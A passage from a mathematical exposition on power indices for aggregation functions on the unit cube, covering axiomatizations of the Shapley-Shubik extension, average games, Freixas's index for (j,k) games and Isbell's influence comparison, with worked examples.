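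In a simple game, the corresponding change makes one losing coalition winning. For example, in the four-agent game where agent 1 wins with any partner but the other three together lose, the indices are (¾, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12). If {2,3,4} also wins, each of its members gains 1/12 and agent 1 loses ¼, so the indices become (½, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙), as in [3; 2, 1, 1, 1].

**Theorem (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2019).** For at least three agents, φ is the only measure that has shares summing to 1, gives null agents a share of 0, satisfies homogeneous increments sharing, and assigns to every function the limit of the values for its step-function approximations.

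The theorem applies to every function that suitable step functions approximate uniformly, including all continuous ones. A step function divides the cube into boxes and is constant inside each box. The proof first finds the factors in the axiom by looking at changes that turn some agents into null agents, whose shares must be 0. It then builds an arbitrary step function by starting from the function that is 1 when everyone reports 1 and 0 otherwise, and raising the output one box at a time. The axiom determines how the shares change at each step. Finally, the proof approximates the original function by step functions with finer and finer boxes.

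The axiom rules out the measure that fixes all inputs at ½, because that measure does not change when the output increases on a box that does not contain the fixed inputs. It also rules out squaring the output first, because the effect of an increase would then depend on how high the output already was.

The conditions omit equal treatment of interchangeable agents because it follows from the others when there are at least three agents, though not when there are two. Suppose agent 1 speaks first with probability a instead of ½. For x₁x₂², agent 1's average credit is ½ when speaking first and ⅓ when speaking last, so the share is a/2 + (1 − a)/3. This measure satisfies the other conditions for every a. A biased order can satisfy the axiom here because the only coalitions that matter have a single member, who has nobody to share the gain with.

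The proof requires the measure to apply to step functions, which have jumps and so are not simple aggregation functions. The axiom also rarely applies when only continuous functions are allowed, because an increase that stops at the edge of a box usually creates a jump.

### The average game

*Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* (2020) uses a different axiom and avoids approximation. A function's average game assigns each coalition its average potential influence for uniform inputs, and the Shapley value of this game gives the shares under φ. The new axiom, average convexity, requires that if two weighted averages of functions have the same average game, then the same weighted averages of the functions' shares are equal.

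**Theorem (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2020).** φ is the only measure that satisfies average convexity, gives shares that sum to 1, treats interchangeable agents alike and gives null agents nothing.

The function x₁x₂² illustrates the method. Its average game gives 1/3 to agent 1, 1/2 to agent 2 and 1 to both together. The function

g(x) = x₁/6 + x₂/3 + min(x₁, x₂)²/2

has the same average game. For agent 1 alone, for example, the first term contributes 1/6, the second nothing, and the third half the average of x₂², which is another 1/6. The shares for the parts of g follow from the other conditions. They are (1, 0) for x₁, (0, 1) for x₂ and, by symmetry, (½, ½) for the squared minimum. By average convexity, the shares for x₁x₂² must be

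(1, 0)/6 + (0, 1)/3 + (½, ½)/2 = (5/12, 7/12).

The published proof works the same way for any number of agents. It builds on functions that output 1 when every member of a set S reports exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. The average games of these functions are the unanimity games, and every average game is a combination of unanimity games. Moving any terms with negative coefficients to the other side of the equation turns both sides into weighted averages.

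These building blocks have jumps, but squared minima can replace them. If we write the average game of the squared minimum over S as a combination of unanimity games, the coefficient for S is never 0; for example, it is 1, ⅓ and ½ for sets of one, two and three agents. The squared minima can therefore generate every average game, and the theorem holds even if the measure applies only to simple aggregation functions. Ordinary minima would not work, since min(x₁, x₂) has the same average game as (x₁ + x₂)/2.

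The paper also shows that none of its four conditions is redundant. For example, the average of φ and an equal division satisfies every condition except the one on null agents.

Both systems of axioms assume more than Dubey's did. Homogeneous increments sharing measures boxes by volume, and average convexity compares averages over uniform inputs, so both axioms assume that all lists of inputs are equally likely. If we replaced volume with another probability distribution that treats the agents alike, the corresponding axioms would support a different measure. Average convexity also comes close to assuming the result, since it makes importance depend only on the average game. The theorems are therefore most useful to someone who already accepts uniform inputs and wants to know what else φ requires.

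### What happens inside the cube

The average game also uses only outputs at points where at least one agent reports 0 or 1, which Kurz and colleagues mention as a possible objection to φ. Two functions that agree on the boundary of the cube therefore have the same shares, however much they differ inside. For example, x₁x₂² and min(x₁, x₂²) agree whenever either input is 0 or 1, so both have shares (5/12, 7/12). At (½, ½), however, the first gives ⅛ and the second ¼. Giving them the same shares seems odd for a committee whose members rarely report 0 or 1.

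The same is true of ψ, though this can be partly defended. The derivative of f with respect to xᵢ at a point measures how strongly agent i influences the output there. If f is continuously differentiable, integrating this derivative from xᵢ = 0 to xᵢ = 1 gives the difference between the end values, so the unnormalised ψ is the average of the derivative over the whole cube. If a change to f inside the cube makes the output more sensitive to an agent in one region, it must make the output less sensitive to that agent elsewhere on the same line. This does not help if the inputs are usually in the middle, because the derivatives should then be weighted by how often the inputs occur, and values inside the cube will matter.

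### From a finite scale to the interval

The shares under φ also match the index that Josep Freixas defined in 2005 for (j,k) simple games, which model votes with j input levels and k output levels. He defined it by counting how many possible results each announcement rules out.

Kurz and colleagues turn such a game into a function on the cube by dividing [0,1] into j intervals of equal length. They read an input in the first interval as level 0, an input in the second as level 1, and so on, and divide the output level by k − 1. Each combination of input levels then corresponds to a box of volume 1/jⁿ, and on the border between boxes they take the average of the neighbouring values. Averaging over the cube therefore gives the same result as averaging over all combinations of levels, so the shares under φ are exactly those of Freixas's index.

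The following table shows the output level for two agents in an example of a (3,3) game from *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels*.

| | Agent 2: level 0 | Agent 2: level 1 | Agent 2: level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: level 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 1: level 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 1: level 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If agent 2 has already chosen level 0, 1 or 2, agent 1 can move the output by two levels, one level or none, respectively. As a share of the full two-level range, this averages ½. Agent 2 can move the output by two levels unless agent 1 has chosen level 2, in which case agent 2 can't move it at all, so the average is ⅔. The range has length 1 before anyone chooses, so agent 1 gets 1 − ⅔ = ⅓ for choosing first and ½ for choosing last, which averages 5/12. Agent 2 gets 7/12. The function x₁x₂² happens to give the same shares, although the two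 average games differ.

Equal intervals represent the assumption that all levels are equally likely. The choice of division points does not matter with two input levels, but it can with three, because the shares may then depend on how often agents choose the middle level. The shares depend on this in Felsenthal and Machover's rule with abstention.

### Comparing agents without a distribution

Sometimes one can tell which of two agents is more influential without assuming anything about the inputs. John Isbell introduced such a comparison for simple games in 1958, and *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* extends it to the interval. Agent i is at least as influential as agent j if, for any two input values, giving the higher one to i and the lower one to j never produces a lower output than the reverse. In x₁x₂², agent 2 is at least as influential as agent 1, because ab² ≥ a²b whenever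 b ≥ a.

In a weighted mean or a weighted median without ties, an agent with more weight is always at least as influential as one with less. So any two agents are comparable in influence, as they are in every rule that applies an increasing function to a weighted mean.

Both importance measures preserve this relation. Suppose i is at least as influential as j, and let S be a set of silent agents that contains neither. Compare the range of outputs when i is also silent with the range when j is silent instead, giving the one who has spoken the same input a in both cases. When i is silent, the highest possible output is at least as high, because i has the 1 and j has a, and the lowest is at least as low, because i has the 0. The range is therefore at least as long. Averaging over a and the other inputs shows that S with i has at least as high a value in the average game as S with j, so i's share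 is at least as large as j's under φ and, taking S to be empty, under ψ. This also confirms that a heavier agent in a weighted median without ties cannot have a smaller share, contrary to the appendix's conclusion.

The converse fails, since two agents can have equal shares without being comparable. Under (x₁¹⁰⁰ + x₂)/2, each agent has a share of ½. If the inputs are 1 and 0.9, the output is 0.95 when agent 1 has the higher input and about 0.5 when agent 2 does. If the inputs are 0.9 and 0, the output is almost 0 when agent 1 has the higher input and 0.45 when agent 2 does. Agent 1 is more influential near the top of the scale and agent 2 everywhere else, so any ranking of the two depends on which inputs one expects.
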